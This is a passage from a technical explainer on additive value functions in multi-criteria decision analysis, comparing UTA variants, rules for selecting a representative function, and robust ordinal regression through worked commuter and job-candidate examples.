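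Their first method, *UTA-poly*, uses one polynomial per criterion, such as p₀ + p₁x + p₂x² + p₃x³. The performance x is known, so x² and x³ are ordinary numbers and the score is still linear in the unknown coefficients. The hard part is monotonicity, because a polynomial can dip between any two points where a program checks it. A theorem of Hilbert's solves this. A polynomial is never negative between v₁ and v₂ exactly when it equals

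(x − v₁)·q(x) + (v₂ − x)·r(x)

for some q and r that are sums of squared polynomials. UTA-poly requires the slope of each curve to have this form. Take the curve 2x − x² on a scale from 0 to 1. Its slope is 2 − 2x, which equals x·0 + (1 − x)·2, and 0 and 2 are both squares of real numbers. The curve therefore never falls on that scale, although it would fall beyond 1.

A sum of squares corresponds to a *positive semidefinite* matrix, which never gives a negative number when multiplied on both sides by the same vector. *Semidefinite programming* extends linear programming to problems whose unknowns are such matrices. The second method, *UTA-splines*, joins several polynomials at equally spaced breakpoints and usually makes their slopes and curvatures match there. It reduces to ordinary UTA when the polynomials have degree 1, and to UTA-poly when there is only one piece.

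Sobrie and colleagues tested both methods on eight invented value functions, four with three criteria and four with five. The curves included straight pieces, S-shapes, exponentials and polynomials. A simulated decision maker ranked between 10 and 100 random alternatives without error, and the fitted function then ranked 1,000 new ones. They repeated each test with ten random samples. The rankings of the new alternatives improved as the degree rose from 1 to 4 with one polynomial per criterion, and as the number of pieces rose from one to five with polynomials of degree 3. The largest problem, with 100 alternatives and five criteria, took about 6 seconds.

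These results show that flexible curves recover curved preferences better than straight lines do. They don't show whether smooth curves are better than the same number of straight pieces, which Sobrie and colleagues left for later work. The simulated decision makers also made no mistakes, and Sobrie and colleagues warn that extra pieces can cause *overfitting*, in which a function fits its examples closely but predicts new cases badly. That risk is greater in decision analysis, where there are usually a few dozen examples at most.

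Smoothness can also exclude plausible preferences. A quadratic curve that never falls must give the middle of the scale between a quarter and three-quarters of the criterion's weight, so a fare of 16 could not be nearly as good as a fare of 2. The value of the midpoint determines the rest of the curve. A higher degree loosens this restriction, but the curve would still change gradually even for a person with a sharp cut-off, like the parent who must arrive within 20 minutes. More than one smooth function can still fit the ranking.

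### Simple functions and fewer criteria

*Regularisation* leaves flexible curves available but penalises complicated ones. The small penalty on uneven steps that made UTADIS more stable in the previous section is an example. Zhou, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Disaggregation Analysis with Criteria Selection in a Regularization Framework*, add a penalty for every criterion the function uses. Their reason is that people have limited attention and may judge alternatives on only a few of the criteria in the table. The program minimises

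K·Σ[σ⁺(a) + σ⁻(a)] + p·φ + n

The sum is the total error from UTASTAR, and n is the number of criteria in use. φ limits how much two neighbouring steps on any criterion may differ, so φ = 0 makes every curve a straight line. The analyst chooses K, the importance of fitting the examples, and p, the importance of straightness compared with having few criteria. A 0–1 variable turns each criterion on or off. If some function reproduces all the statements, the analyst can require an exact fit and drop the error term.

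Zhou and colleagues illustrate this with an invented car maker choosing among ten suppliers on ten criteria, most of them environmental. An expert supplies eight pairwise comparisons, and each curve has five equal pieces. All the functions below fit the eight comparisons exactly.

| p | Criteria used | φ | Top four suppliers, in order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 or less | Green image, pollution | 0.071 | 2, 5, 4, 1 |
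| 20 to 180 | The same two and green product innovation | 0.005 | 2, 5, 1, 4 |
| 200 or more | Green image, pollution, quality management, life-cycle cost | 0 | 5, 1, 2, 4 |

The switches follow from the penalty. At p = 10, the total is 10 × 0.071 + 2 = 2.71 with two criteria and 3.05 with three. At p = 100, the totals are 9.1 and 3.5, because the third criterion makes the curves straighter, which lowers the total by more than the extra criterion adds.

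Zhou and colleagues consider the differences between the rankings minor because the same four suppliers always lead. That is fair for a shortlist, but a buyer who needs one supplier would choose number 2 or number 5 depending on p, and none of the expert's eight comparisons includes supplier 2. An expert on suppliers is also unlikely to have a view on how much straighter the marginal value functions must be to justify using one more criterion.

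Zhou and colleagues then list all 17 sets of criteria that can reproduce the comparisons, but only if no criterion is removed. Pollution belongs to 13 of these sets. No criterion belongs to all of them, and every criterion belongs to at least three. They take a high count as a sign that the expert probably relied on a criterion. Green image belongs to only three sets, which makes it among the least likely by this measure, yet the penalty selected it at every value of p. Two reasonable ways of favoring simplicity therefore give different answers about which criteria the expert used.

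The number of breakpoints also affects how many criteria are needed to explain the comparisons. Green image and green competencies are enough when each curve has five or six pieces, but a third criterion is needed when each has four.

A function with fewer criteria is easier to explain and may overfit less, though the supplier example has no further judgments to test its predictions against. The expert would have to believe that criteria not needed to explain eight comparisons don't matter for the other suppliers either. Eight comparisons are weak evidence for that, and the analyst could instead ask the expert which criteria they considered.

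### Criteria without a fixed direction

All these families assume that the analyst knows which direction is better. For room temperature or the length of a holiday, the best level may lie in the middle. *Integrating Response Time and Attention Duration in Bayesian Preference Learning* handles such criteria by letting the steps between breakpoints be negative as well as positive. The worst level may then lie anywhere on the scale, which complicates normalisation, and dominance is no longer enough to decide any comparison. If the commuter's curves could fall, METRO2 would not be guaranteed a higher score than BUS, even though it is cheaper and faster. If the decision maker can name the ideal level, and exceeding it is as bad as falling short by the same amount, it is simpler to redefine the criterion as the distance from that level.

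## Rules that select one value function

Once the analyst has fixed the breakpoints, the commuter's compatible set still has six dimensions, so a program that returns one function needs a rule for selecting it. The simplest is to take the solver's first answer. py-mcda's *Multi Attribute Value Theory*, a guide to a Python package, does this with a ranking of ten cars from Jacquet-Lagrèze and Siskos's 1982 article. UTA and UTASTAR both reproduce the ranking without error, using the same breakpoints and the same threshold of 0.01, so both select from the same set of compatible functions. But the top car, a Peugeot 505, scores 0.50 in UTA's solution and 0.95 in UTASTAR's, on a scale where a car with the best level on every criterion would score 1.

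Many researchers have proposed rules to replace this accidental choice. Wójcik, Kadziński and Ciomek (2022), in *Selection of a representative sorting model in a preference disaggregation setting*, review sixteen of them for UTADIS, a variant of UTA that sorts alternatives into categories. They think a single function is worth having because people without training can read its curves and scores, whereas an infinite set of functions is abstract. Most of the rules are designed either to keep the ranked alternatives well apart or to find the middle of the compatible set.

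### Averaging extreme solutions

Jacquet-Lagrèze and Siskos's own rule has two steps:

- for each criterion, find the compatible function that gives it the highest weight, and the one that gives it the lowest
- average all these functions, breakpoint by breakpoint

If the minimum error is positive, the search covers functions whose total error is at most slightly above it. With n criteria there are 2n linear programs, one to maximise and one to minimise each weight. Siskos and Grigoroudis note that an analyst with many criteria can skip the minimisations. The published UTASTAR solution for the commuter uses only the three maximisations. The functions that maximise the weights of price, time and comfort give price weights of 0.9375, 0.05 and 0.53125 respectively, which average 0.506. The average weights for time and comfort are 0.342 and 0.152. With these average weights, RER scores 0.856,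 the two metro routes 0.523, BUS 0.473 and TAXI 0.152.

The set is convex, so the average is always compatible, and it avoids the most lopsided functions. But Sobrie and colleagues point out that UTASTAR does not formally define a representative function. Its average only tends to lie near the middle. Siskos and Grigoroudis add that the average is less representative when the extreme solutions differ widely, as they do here.

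The average can also depend on the solver, which it was meant to prevent. The weight of time reaches its maximum of 0.95 whenever the steps from 30 to 20 minutes and from 20 to 10 minutes add up to 0.95 and each is at least 0.05. The published average uses steps of 0.05 and 0.90. A solver that returned 0.90 and 0.05 would lead to the same three average weights but a very different curve for time. For example, a slower version of Fast that costs 30, takes 20 minutes and offers no chance of a seat scores 0.017 with the published average and 0.30 with the other one. Comfortable scores 0.152 with both, so which of the two rides ranks higher depends on the solver.

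Solving all six programs makes matters worse for this commuter, because at least two of them have many solutions. When comfort has its lowest weight, 0, price can have any weight from 0.05 to 0.90. When time has its lowest weight, price can have any weight from 0.70 to 0.90. Depending on which solutions the software returns, the average of the six functions can have weights of 0.56 for price and 0.35 for time, which rank Cheap above Fast, or 0.39 and 0.49, which rank Fast above Cheap.

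### Widening the gaps

Following a suggestion by Srinivasan and Shocker, Beuthe and Scannella maximised the discrimination threshold δ instead of fixing its value. Their first rule, UTAMP1, applies when some function fits without error. It keeps UTA's ranking, monotonicity and normalisation constraints, drops the error terms and maximises δ. Prefcalc offered the same rule, which gave brakes almost no weight in Thierry's case.

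The commuter's solution can be worked out by hand. The three gaps in the ranking add up to U(RER) − U(TAXI), which cannot exceed 1, so δ cannot exceed 1/3. It reaches 1/3 only if RER scores 1 and TAXI scores 0. RER costs 3 instead of 2, so it can score 1 only if cutting the price from 16 to 2 is worth nothing. It offers only a little chance of a seat, so the two higher comfort steps must also be worth nothing. The tie between the metro routes then forces the lowest comfort step to 0, and TAXI's score of 0 means that cutting a journey from 40 to 30 minutes is worth nothing. The remaining steps are the price cut from 30 to 16 and the time cuts from 30 to 20 and from 20 to 10 minutes. Each must be worth exactly 1/3, so the weights are 1/3 for price, 2/3 for time and 0 for comfort.

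With the UTAMP1 function, every score could change by almost 1/6 without reversing a stated preference, compared with 0.025 for the solver's first solution. But this margin protects only the comparisons the commuter has already made. It also comes from an implausible account of the tie, in which neither METRO1's better chance of a seat nor its higher fare affects its score. A natural reading is that the better chance of a seat just makes up for the higher fare.

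UTAMP1 does not always select a single function. In one of Beuthe and Scannella's tests, on Belgian road projects, the weight of safety could range from 0.236 to 0.314 under ordinary UTA and still from 0.269 to 0.295 under UTAMP1.

Beuthe and Scannella's second rule, UTAMP2, also discourages flat curves. It requires every step between neighbouring breakpoints to be worth at least s, and maximises δ + s. They consider the sum legitimate because both quantities are in units of value. The shared unit makes the sum meaningful, but it doesn't establish that widening the gap between two routes is as desirable as raising the smallest step by the same amount.

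For the commuter, maximizing the plain sum in UTAMP2 gives the same function as UTAMP1, with flat stretches and no added value for a seat. The tie makes the price cut from 16 to 2 worth seven times the two lower comfort steps together, so it must be worth at least 14s. Raising s by 0.01 therefore leaves less value for the other steps and lowers the best possible δ by about 0.023, so the sum is largest when s is 0. Beuthe and Scannella suggest a weighted sum for such cases. If s counts three times as much as δ, the solution has s = 1/28 and δ = 1/4, with weights of 0.536 for price, 0.357 for time and 0.107 for comfort. Any multiple between 7/3 and 7 gives the same function.

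*Selection of a representative value function in robust multiple criteria ranking* describes UTAMP2 as intended to make the curves as close to straight as possible. It can fail to do so, as it does with the commuter's price curve. In the weighted solution, the cut from 30 to 16 is worth 0.036 and the equally large cut from 16 to 2 is worth 0.5, although perfectly straight curves also fit the ranking.

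### Spreading the error

When no function fits the ranking, many functions may share the smallest total error, z*. Despotis, Yannacopoulos and Zopounidis proposed a second linear program to choose among them:

- minimise E
- subject to σ⁺(a) ≤ E and σ⁻(a) ≤ E for every reference alternative
- total error ≤ z* + ε, where ε is very small
- all the constraints of UTASTAR

The program searches for a function with no large individual error, because one badly misplaced alternative may damage the ranking more than several slightly misplaced ones. According to Beuthe and Scannella, the resulting rankings are often better, though the solution may still not be unique.

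The second commuter's two statements about seats contradict each other, and the smallest possible total error is 0.1. Among the functions with that total, the rule selects the one that treats the cheaper ride without a seat and the more expensive ride with a likely seat as equally good, because the error can then be split into 0.025 on each of the four rides. Without the error corrections, this function gives the two rides in each pair equal scores, so it reproduces neither of the commuter's strict preferences. A function with an error of 0.05 on each of the two long rides would have reproduced the preference about the short ride.

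Sharing the error evenly makes sense if every judgment is slightly imprecise, but it distorts the function to fit a mistake if one statement is wrong and the other is right. The rule also can't choose among the first commuter's compatible functions, because they all have errors of 0 and therefore the same E of 0.

### The analytic centre

The remaining rules define the middle of the polytope directly. Bous, Fortemps and colleagues (2010), in *ACUTA*, argued that existing methods settled the choice of function "sometimes arbitrarily" and proposed the *analytic centre* instead. It depends on the *slack* of each constraint, the amount by which a function exceeds the minimum that the constraint requires. The analytic centre is the function with the largest product of slacks. In practice, a program maximises the sum of their logarithms, which gives the same answer:

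maximise Σ log(wᵢⱼ) + Σ log(U(a) − U(b) − δ)

The first sum covers all the steps, and the second covers the strict preferences. *Adaptive Preference Elicitation in Preference Robust CPT-Based Shortfall* (2026) uses the same centre in a newer elicitation method and describes it as the point with the largest product of distances to the boundaries.

If any slack is 0, the product is 0, so the centre does not lie on any boundary. Every step up a criterion's scale therefore adds some value, and every criterion has some weight. The logarithms also guarantee a unique solution. They make the problem nonlinear, but it can be solved with Newton's method, which repeatedly improves a trial solution using the slope and curvature of the objective.

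The commuter's problem has eleven slacks, eight for the steps and three for the strict preferences. With δ = 0.05, the analytic centre has weights of about 0.497 for price, 0.399 for time and 0.104 for comfort. It assigns value to both price cuts (0.165 and 0.332) and to all three cuts in journey time. This is a much more believable description of a commuter than the solver's first solution or the UTAMP1 function.

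The position of this centre, however, depends on how the analyst writes the constraints. If the only unknown is a number x between 0 and 1, the slacks are x and 1 − x, and their product is largest at x = 1/2. If the analyst writes the upper bound twice, the permitted numbers stay the same, but the product becomes x(1 − x)², which is largest at x = 1/3. Atkinson and Vaidya (1992), in *A scaling technique for finding the weighted analytic center of a polytope*, generalize this example. If the lower bound counts W times and the upper bound once, the centre lies at W/(1 + W). They also note that any point inside a polytope can be its analytic centre, given suitable weights on the constraints.

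Redundant preference statements are easy to enter, even though nobody would knowingly type the same bound twice. The commuter's ranking contains nine strict preferences, but the tie and the three preferences between neighbours imply the other six. Someone who entered separate comparisons instead of a ranking might well list all nine. Because the metro routes tie, preferring RER to METRO2 gives exactly the same constraint as preferring RER to METRO1.

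| Constraints in the product | Price | Time | Comfort | Best of the three new options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight steps, three strict preferences | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 | Cheap |
| Eight steps, all nine strict preferences | 0.43 | 0.50 | 0.07 | Fast |

The compatible set is the same in both rows, but the six extra statements put Fast ahead of Cheap because they make the leads of RER over the metro and of the metro over BUS count several more times. A higher weight on time increases both leads.

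If repeating a statement is a way to stress it, that would be a reason to let the commuter say which comparisons deserve extra weight. It would not justify making the weights depend on whether the commuter filled in a ranking or a list of pairs.

A better remedy is to delete every redundant constraint before calculating the centre, which makes the answer definite. This takes care because even the shorter list contains a redundant constraint, the one that keeps the value of the price cut from 16 to 2 from being negative. The tie makes that cut worth seven times the sum of two comfort steps, so its value can't be negative if theirs aren't. Deleting this constraint moves the weights to about 0.47, 0.44 and 0.10. Cheap is still first, but its lead over Fast falls from 0.10 to 0.03.

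The choice of breakpoints also affects the analytic centre, since each extra piece adds a slack. If the commuter had ranked nothing, the analytic centre would make all eight steps equally valuable. Price would then have a weight of 0.25 and the other two criteria 0.375 each, only because the analyst had divided price into two pieces and the others into three. Maximising the smallest step, s, would give the same weights.

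### The Chebyshev centre

The *Chebyshev centre* is the midpoint of the largest ball that fits inside the polytope. Unlike the analytic centre, it needs only a linear program:

- maximise r
- subject to wᵢⱼ ≥ r for every step
- U(a) − U(b) − δ ≥ n·r for each strict preference
- the ties and normalisation

Here r is the radius of the ball, and n, which converts a difference in score into a distance, is the square root of the sum of the squared coefficients in that constraint. For BUS above TAXI the coefficients are 1, 5/7, −1, −1, −1 and −1, so n is about 2.35.

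This solution is equally distant only from the boundaries that the ball touches, although Wójcik and colleagues call it central on the grounds that it is equally distant from all the essential inequality constraints. The commuter's solution has r = 0.044 and weights of 0.665 for price, 0.202 for time and 0.133 for comfort, and its ball touches seven of the eleven boundaries.

The tie has a large effect here too. Each comfort step must be worth at least r, so the price cut from 16 to 2 must be worth at least 14r, or 0.62. The price cut from 30 to 16 is worth only 0.044. This function gives a fare of 16 nearly the same value as a fare of 30, whereas the UTAMP1 function gives it the same value as a fare of 2.

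The formula measures distances in the eight-dimensional space of all the steps, but the compatible functions lie in a flat six-dimensional slice of it. Measuring the ball within that slice changes the weights to about 0.64, 0.23 and 0.14.

Distances also depend on the choice of unknowns. In a problem with no ranking, one criterion with two steps and another with one, the formula makes each step worth 1/3 if the unknowns are the steps, as in UTASTAR. If the unknowns are the marginal values at the breakpoints, as in the original UTA, the condition that the first curve must not fall between its upper two breakpoints involves two unknowns, so n is √2 instead of 1. The steps are then worth 0.29 and 0.41 on the first criterion and 0.29 on the second. Both formulations allow the same functions, and the analytic centre makes every step worth 1/3 in both.

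Redundant statements are less of a problem, because a boundary that lies outside the polytope cannot shrink a ball inside it. But the largest ball may fit in more than one place. In a rectangle one unit wide and three units long, the largest circle has a radius of one half and can slide along the middle, and its centre is a Chebyshev centre at every position.

### The rules compared

All the functions in the next table reproduce the commuter's ranking of the five routes without error, with gaps of at least 0.05.

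| Rule | Price | Time | Comfort | Order of the new options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solver's first solution | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.40 | Cheap, Comfortable, Fast |
| Average of three extremes | 0.506 | 0.342 | 0.152 | Cheap, Fast, Comfortable |
| UTAMP1, and UTAMP2 with a plain sum | 0.333 | 0.667 | 0 | Fast, Cheap, Comfortable |
| UTAMP2 with s counted three times | 0.536 | 0.357 | 0.107 | Cheap, Fast, Comfortable |
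| Analytic centre, neighbours only | 0.497 | 0.399 | 0.104 | Cheap, Fast, Comfortable |
| Chebyshev centre | 0.665 | 0.202 | 0.133 | Cheap, Fast, Comfortable |

The solver, the average and the largest gap, shown in the first three rows, give three different orders for these options, which are the only orders that the ranking permits.

Four of the six rows agree on one order, but this is weak evidence that the commuter holds it, because the rules all work from the same ranking and breakpoints. Several of them also give every step some value, which, because of the tie, leads to a high weight for price. Minimising changes of slope, another procedure in Wójcik and colleagues' review, would not settle the order. Every compatible straight-line function satisfies that rule perfectly, and some of these functions put Cheap first while others put Fast first.

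The *UTASTAR* module in diviz, a widely available software workbench for multi-criteria analysis, lets the user choose from a menu the analytic centre, the mean value, the largest δ or no further rule, which is the default. A commuter would see Fast ranked first among the new options with the largest δ, but Cheap with the mean value. The menu lists these settings only by their technical names, so the commuter would have no reason to suspect that the setting could determine which of the two rides comes first.

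### Unique but no better supported

A rule with a unique solution does have practical advantages. Two analysts who use the same ranking, breakpoints, threshold, constraints and rule will obtain the same function, whichever solver they use. They can therefore check each other's work, and when their results differ, they know to look for a difference in the inputs.

Reproducibility is a property of the calculation, though, and is easy to achieve. For this commuter, the rule "give price the highest possible weight" also has exactly one solution, with weights of 0.9375, 0.0375 and 0.025. Any two analysts would find it, but neither would conclude that the commuter cares about almost nothing but money. The analytic centre is unique because of the logarithms in its objective, and it would still be unique if the commuter had compared only two routes. Atkinson and Vaidya's result implies that an analyst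 could make any other function inside the polytope the unique answer by changing the weights on the constraints.

Every function in the table reproduces the ranking, so the ranking supports them all equally. Only another statement from the commuter could distinguish between them. For example, if the commuter said that Fast was better than Cheap, that would support UTAMP1 and count against the other five.

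An analyst who must report one weight, and has no idea where in the allowed range the truth lies, can still reasonably choose a central function to limit the worst possible error. The ranking allows a weight on price anywhere from 0.05 to 0.94, so an estimate near 0.5 can be wrong by at most about 0.45, whereas an estimate of 0.94 could be wrong by 0.89. But this does not settle a close comparison such as Cheap against Fast, whose scores are so similar near the middle of the set that a small change in the definition of the centre is enough to reverse their order.

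*Selection of a representative value function in robust multiple criteria ranking* proposes a single function that illustrates conclusions drawn from the whole set of compatible functions. An analyst who uses a simpler rule can at least report the results under two or three others. For the commuter, this would show that Comfortable never comes first and that the choice between Cheap and Fast depends on the rule.

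## Conclusions that hold for every compatible value function

The selection rules in the previous section disagree about Cheap and Fast, but all of them rank Cheap above Comfortable. No other rule could reverse that order, because every compatible function gives Cheap the higher score. Greco, Mousseau and Słowiński designed UTA-GMS, named after their initials, around conclusions of this kind. For every pair of alternatives, the method checks whether all compatible functions agree on which ranks higher.

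It reports two relations:

- a is *necessarily preferred* to b if U(a) ≥ U(b) for every compatible value function
- a is *possibly preferred* to b if U(a) ≥ U(b) for at least one compatible value function

Both definitions allow ties, so "preferred" here means "at least as good". If no function is compatible with the statements, neither relation is meaningful, and the analyst must first deal with the contradiction.

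### From one stated preference to others

The commuter ranked BUS above TAXI. Now compare Cheap, which costs 2, takes 40 minutes and offers no chance of a seat, with a ride that costs 30, takes 30 minutes and offers a great chance of one. The second ride is faster and more comfortable, so neither dominates the other. The ranking still settles the comparison:

u₁(2) ≥ u₁(6) > u₂(30) + u₃(3) ≥ u₂(30) + u₃(2)

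The terms, from left to right, are the scores of Cheap, BUS, TAXI and the other ride. The outer inequalities hold because a better level is never worth less, and the middle one holds because the commuter said they prefer BUS to TAXI. Cheap is therefore necessarily preferred to the other ride, whatever the shape of the curves.

Other conclusions depend on the scores being sums. The tie between the metro routes implies that u₁(4) + u₃(2) = u₁(2), because both routes take 20 minutes and the value of that time cancels out. Adding the value of a 40-minute travel time to both sides preserves the equality, so Cheap must tie with a 40-minute ride that costs 4 and offers a great chance of a seat, even though the commuter has never compared two such rides.

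*Explaining robust additive utility models by sequences of preference swaps* (Belahcene, Labreuche and colleagues, 2015) criticises UTA for "choosing an arbitrary completion" and recommends necessary preference as the cautious alternative. It also proves that, to check whether x is necessarily preferred to y, the analyst can worsen each level of x to the nearest level that occurs in the stated comparisons, and improve each level of y in the same way. For example, compare a 40-minute ride that costs 5, without a seat, with a 35-minute ride that costs 30, with a great chance of a seat. The fare of 5 becomes 6 and the 35 minutes become 30. The first ride is now BUS and the second is no better than TAXI, so the first is necessarily preferred.

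### Two linear programs

Longer inferences are hard to find by hand, so UTA-GMS solves two linear programs for a pair of alternatives:

- d(a,b) = the minimum of U(a) − U(b)
- D(a,b) = the maximum of U(a) − U(b)

Both programs search the compatible set, with any new levels of a and b added to the unknowns. Alternative a is necessarily preferred to b exactly when d(a,b) ≥ 0, and possibly preferred exactly when D(a,b) ≥ 0. The smallest value of U(a) − U(b) is the negative of the largest value of U(b) − U(a), so d(a,b) = −D(b,a). An analyst who minimises the difference in both directions for each pair therefore doesn't need to maximise it.

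These are the results for the commuter, with any non-decreasing curves and a threshold of 0.05:

| Difference in score | Smallest | Largest | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap − TAXI | 0.05 | 0.95 | Cheap necessarily preferred |
| Cheap − Comfortable | 0.05 | 0.95 | Cheap necessarily preferred |
| Cheap − Fast | −0.90 | 0.95 | Open |
| Fast − Comfortable | −0.45 | 0.95 | Open |

A fixed threshold can produce necessary preferences that the decision maker's statements do not support. Suppose the commuter's curves are straight lines. Ranking RER above METRO1 then requires ten minutes to be worth at least δ. With δ = 0.05, one unit of money is worth at most 0.027, so every compatible function ranks a 20-minute ride costing 3 above a 30-minute ride costing 2 when neither offers a seat. But a function that values ten minutes at 0.01 and a unit of money at 0.031 also ranks the five routes correctly,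 and it ranks the cheaper ride higher. The threshold excludes this function only because its gap between RER and METRO1 is smaller than δ.

In a later chapter, Greco and colleagues avoid this by making the threshold an unknown, δ. To test whether a is necessarily preferred to b, they add the opposite statement, U(b) ≥ U(a) + δ, and maximise δ. If the maximum is not positive, or if the constraints contradict each other, no compatible function puts b strictly ahead, so a is necessarily preferred. To test for possible preference, they add U(a) ≥ U(b) instead, and a is possibly preferred if δ can still be positive.

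### Properties of the two relations

Necessary preference is transitive. If a is necessarily preferred to b and b to c, every compatible function has U(a) ≥ U(b) and U(b) ≥ U(c), so U(a) ≥ U(c). But the relation can be incomplete. Some compatible functions rank Cheap above Fast and others rank Fast above Cheap, so neither is necessarily preferred to the other.

Possible preference is complete, because every compatible function scores a at least as high as b or b at least as high as a, and a preference is possible if it holds under at least one compatible function. But possible preference need not be transitive. Comfortable is possibly preferred to Fast, and Fast is possibly preferred to Cheap, but Comfortable is not preferred to Cheap under any compatible function. This can happen because the first two preferences never hold under the same function.

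If a is not necessarily preferred to b, some compatible function has U(b) > U(a), so b is possibly preferred to a. If a is necessarily preferred to b and b is possibly preferred to c, then a is possibly preferred to c, because some compatible function ranks b at least as high as c, and every compatible function ranks a at least as high as b. Greco (2018) reports in *Multiattribute Utility Theory, Ordinal Regression and Robust Ordinal Regression* that he and Giarlotta proved in 2013 that a short list of such properties fully characterises pairs of necessary and possible preference relations.

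New statements from the decision maker can only shrink the set of compatible value functions, so necessary preferences continue to hold as long as the new statements do not contradict the old ones. Pairs whose order was open may become settled. If a selection rule picks one function from the set, a new statement can reverse the order of two alternatives even when both orders are still possible.

Whether a preference is necessary depends on the model, the threshold and the commuter's statements. With a threshold of 0.05, Fast is necessarily preferred to Comfortable if the commuter's curves are straight lines, but not if they can have any non-decreasing shape. With a threshold of 0.01, the preference is not necessary even for straight lines. If the commuter ranked BUS above TAXI by mistake, everything derived from that comparison is in doubt.

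### Hiring a sales manager

Greco and colleagues demonstrate the method on candidates for sales manager at AGRITEC, an invented firm that makes farm tools and wants to quadruple its exports in five years. The article mentions 17 candidates, but its table lists only 15. Kadziński and colleagues later borrowed the candidates for their example about straight lines.

Those 15 form 105 pairs, and dominance settles 23 of them. The chief executive, Mr Becault, has attended four interviews and ranks Ferret and Frechet equal first, then Fourny, then Fleichman. His ranking settles another 11 pairs. For example, Frechet dominates Martin, so Ferret, who ties with Frechet, must also be at least as good as Martin. Calvet dominates Fourny, who ranks above Fleichman, so Calvet must be better than Fleichman, although Fleichman has more international experience.

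Becault then adds two candidates he has not interviewed, Martin and El Mrabat, to his ranking. According to Greco and colleagues, no additive value function fits the longer ranking, because the tie between Ferret and Frechet contradicts the preference for Fourny over El Mrabat. The printed scores do not support this, since both functions in the next table fit the whole ranking.

| Candidate | Sales experience | International experience | Human qualities | Becault's rank | Function A | Function B |
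|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ferret | 35 | 62 | 25 | 1 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Frechet | 9 | 62 | 88 | 1 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Martin | 0 | 24 | 73 | 2 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Fourny | 25 | 30 | 12 | 3 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| El Mrabat | 18 | 17 | 14 | 4 | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| Fleichman | 7 | 55 | 12 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Calvet | 26 | 40 | 44 | – | 0.25 | 0.95 |

The marginal values are as follows.

- Function A: sales experience is worth nothing up to 9, 0.10 at 18, 0.20 at 25 and 26, and 0.40 from 35. International experience is worth nothing up to 55 and 0.15 at 62. Human qualities are worth nothing up to 12, 0.05 from 14 to 44, and 0.45 from 73.
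- Function B: sales experience is worth nothing up to 9, 0.20 at 18, 0.40 at 25 and 0.50 from 26. International experience is worth nothing. Human qualities are worth nothing up to 25, 0.45 from 44 to 73, and 0.50 from 88.

The two candidates missing from the table cannot explain the discrepancy, because only the six ranked candidates affect whether a function fits. The scores or the ranking probably contain a misprint. This does not affect the method, but the example does not show the intended contradiction.

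In the published example, Becault resolves the supposed contradiction by dropping El Mrabat and keeping Martin. The new statement, that Martin is better than Fourny, settles four more pairs, including Petron and Psorgos, neither of whom Becault has ranked. Martin beats Fourny only on human qualities, 73 to 12, so that lead must be worth more than Fourny's 25 points of sales experience and slightly greater international experience combined. Petron leads Psorgos on human qualities, 100 to 0, and on international experience. Psorgos leads only on sales experience, 16 to 6, which is part of the range that Martin's lead already outweighs. Petron is therefore necessarily preferred.

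Becault is less sure of his view of Martin than of his views of the people he met. UTA-GMS can account for this by computing one necessary relation from his firm statements alone and another from all his statements. Ferret's advantage over Martin is in the first relation, while Petron's over Psorgos appears only in the second. Greco and colleagues state that the necessary relation is complete at each level of confidence, but this must be a mistake, because with a single level it is the ordinary necessary relation, which is often incomplete.

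Becault still doesn't know whom to hire, although 38 of the 105 pairs are now settled. No candidate is necessarily better than Bassama, Calvet, Ferret, Frechet, Petron or Varlot, though Ferret and Frechet are tied. Calvet could be far behind Ferret, as in function A, or far ahead, as in function B. Interviewing Calvet looks like a sensible next step.

### Adding strength of preference

A ranking says nothing about distances, but people often volunteer such information. Figueira, Greco and Slowinski (2007), in *Building a Set of Additive Value Functions Representing a Reference Preorder*, report that decision makers often describe one preference as at least as strong as another. Their method, GRIP (Generalised Regression with Intensities of Preference), adds such statements to UTA-GMS. If the preference for x over y is at least as strong as the one for w over z, the linear constraint is

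U(x) − U(y) ≥ U(w) − U(z)

The statement can also concern a single criterion, in which case the constraint uses uᵢ instead of U.

One such comparison can settle a question the ranking left open. Suppose the commuter says they prefer BUS to TAXI at least as strongly as they prefer RER to BUS. BUS gets value only from its price, so its value exceeds TAXI's by at most u₁(6). RER is cheaper than BUS and takes 10 minutes, so its value exceeds that of BUS by at least u₂(10). Therefore u₁(6) ≥ u₂(10), and since a fare of 2 is worth at least as much as a fare of 6, Cheap is necessarily preferred to Fast.

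Thierry could have used GRIP to state that he preferred the Nissan to the Mitsubishi Galant more strongly than he preferred the Peugeot to the Nissan. Prefcalc had understated this difference by spacing the three cars almost evenly.

These judgments are still harder and less repeatable than a ranking, but with GRIP the decision maker needs to make only the comparisons that seem clear. Greco and colleagues contrast this with the analytic hierarchy process, a popular method in which the decision maker states how strongly they prefer one alternative to the other, for every pair of alternatives on every criterion. With AGRITEC's 15 candidates and three criteria, the decision maker would have to make 315 such comparisons, plus three about the importance of the criteria.

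### Best and worst ranks

A list of settled and open pairs does not directly tell a decision maker how high or low an alternative could finish. Kadziński, Greco and Słowiński (2012), in *Extreme ranking analysis in robust ordinal regression*, therefore find the best and worst rank of each alternative over all compatible functions. The best rank of a comes from a 0–1 program with one switch v(b) for each other alternative:

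- minimise Σ v(b)
- subject to U(a) − U(b) + M·v(b) ≥ 0 for every other alternative b
- all the constraints on compatible functions

As in the program for deleting statements, M is a constant large enough to cancel a constraint. If a switch is 0, a must score at least as high as b. The minimum is therefore the fewest alternatives that can score above a, and the best rank is that number plus one. The worst rank comes from a similar program that maximizes the number of alternatives strictly above a.

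For the commuter's eight options, the results are:

| Option | Best rank | Worst rank |
|---|---|---|
| RER | 1 | 1 |
| METRO1 | 2 | 3 |
| METRO2 | 2 | 3 |
| Cheap | 2 | 5 |
| BUS | 4 | 6 |
| TAXI | 6 | 7 |
| Comfortable | 6 | 8 |
| Fast | 2 | 8 |

Cheap can share second place with the metro routes if the commuter does not value shortening a journey from 40 to 20 minutes. Fast has by far the widest range, and most of the uncertainty about the other options is about whether Fast ranks ahead of them. To choose a single option, Słowiński (*Constructive Preference Learning*, 2021) suggests keeping those whose best rank is 1, which here leaves only RER.

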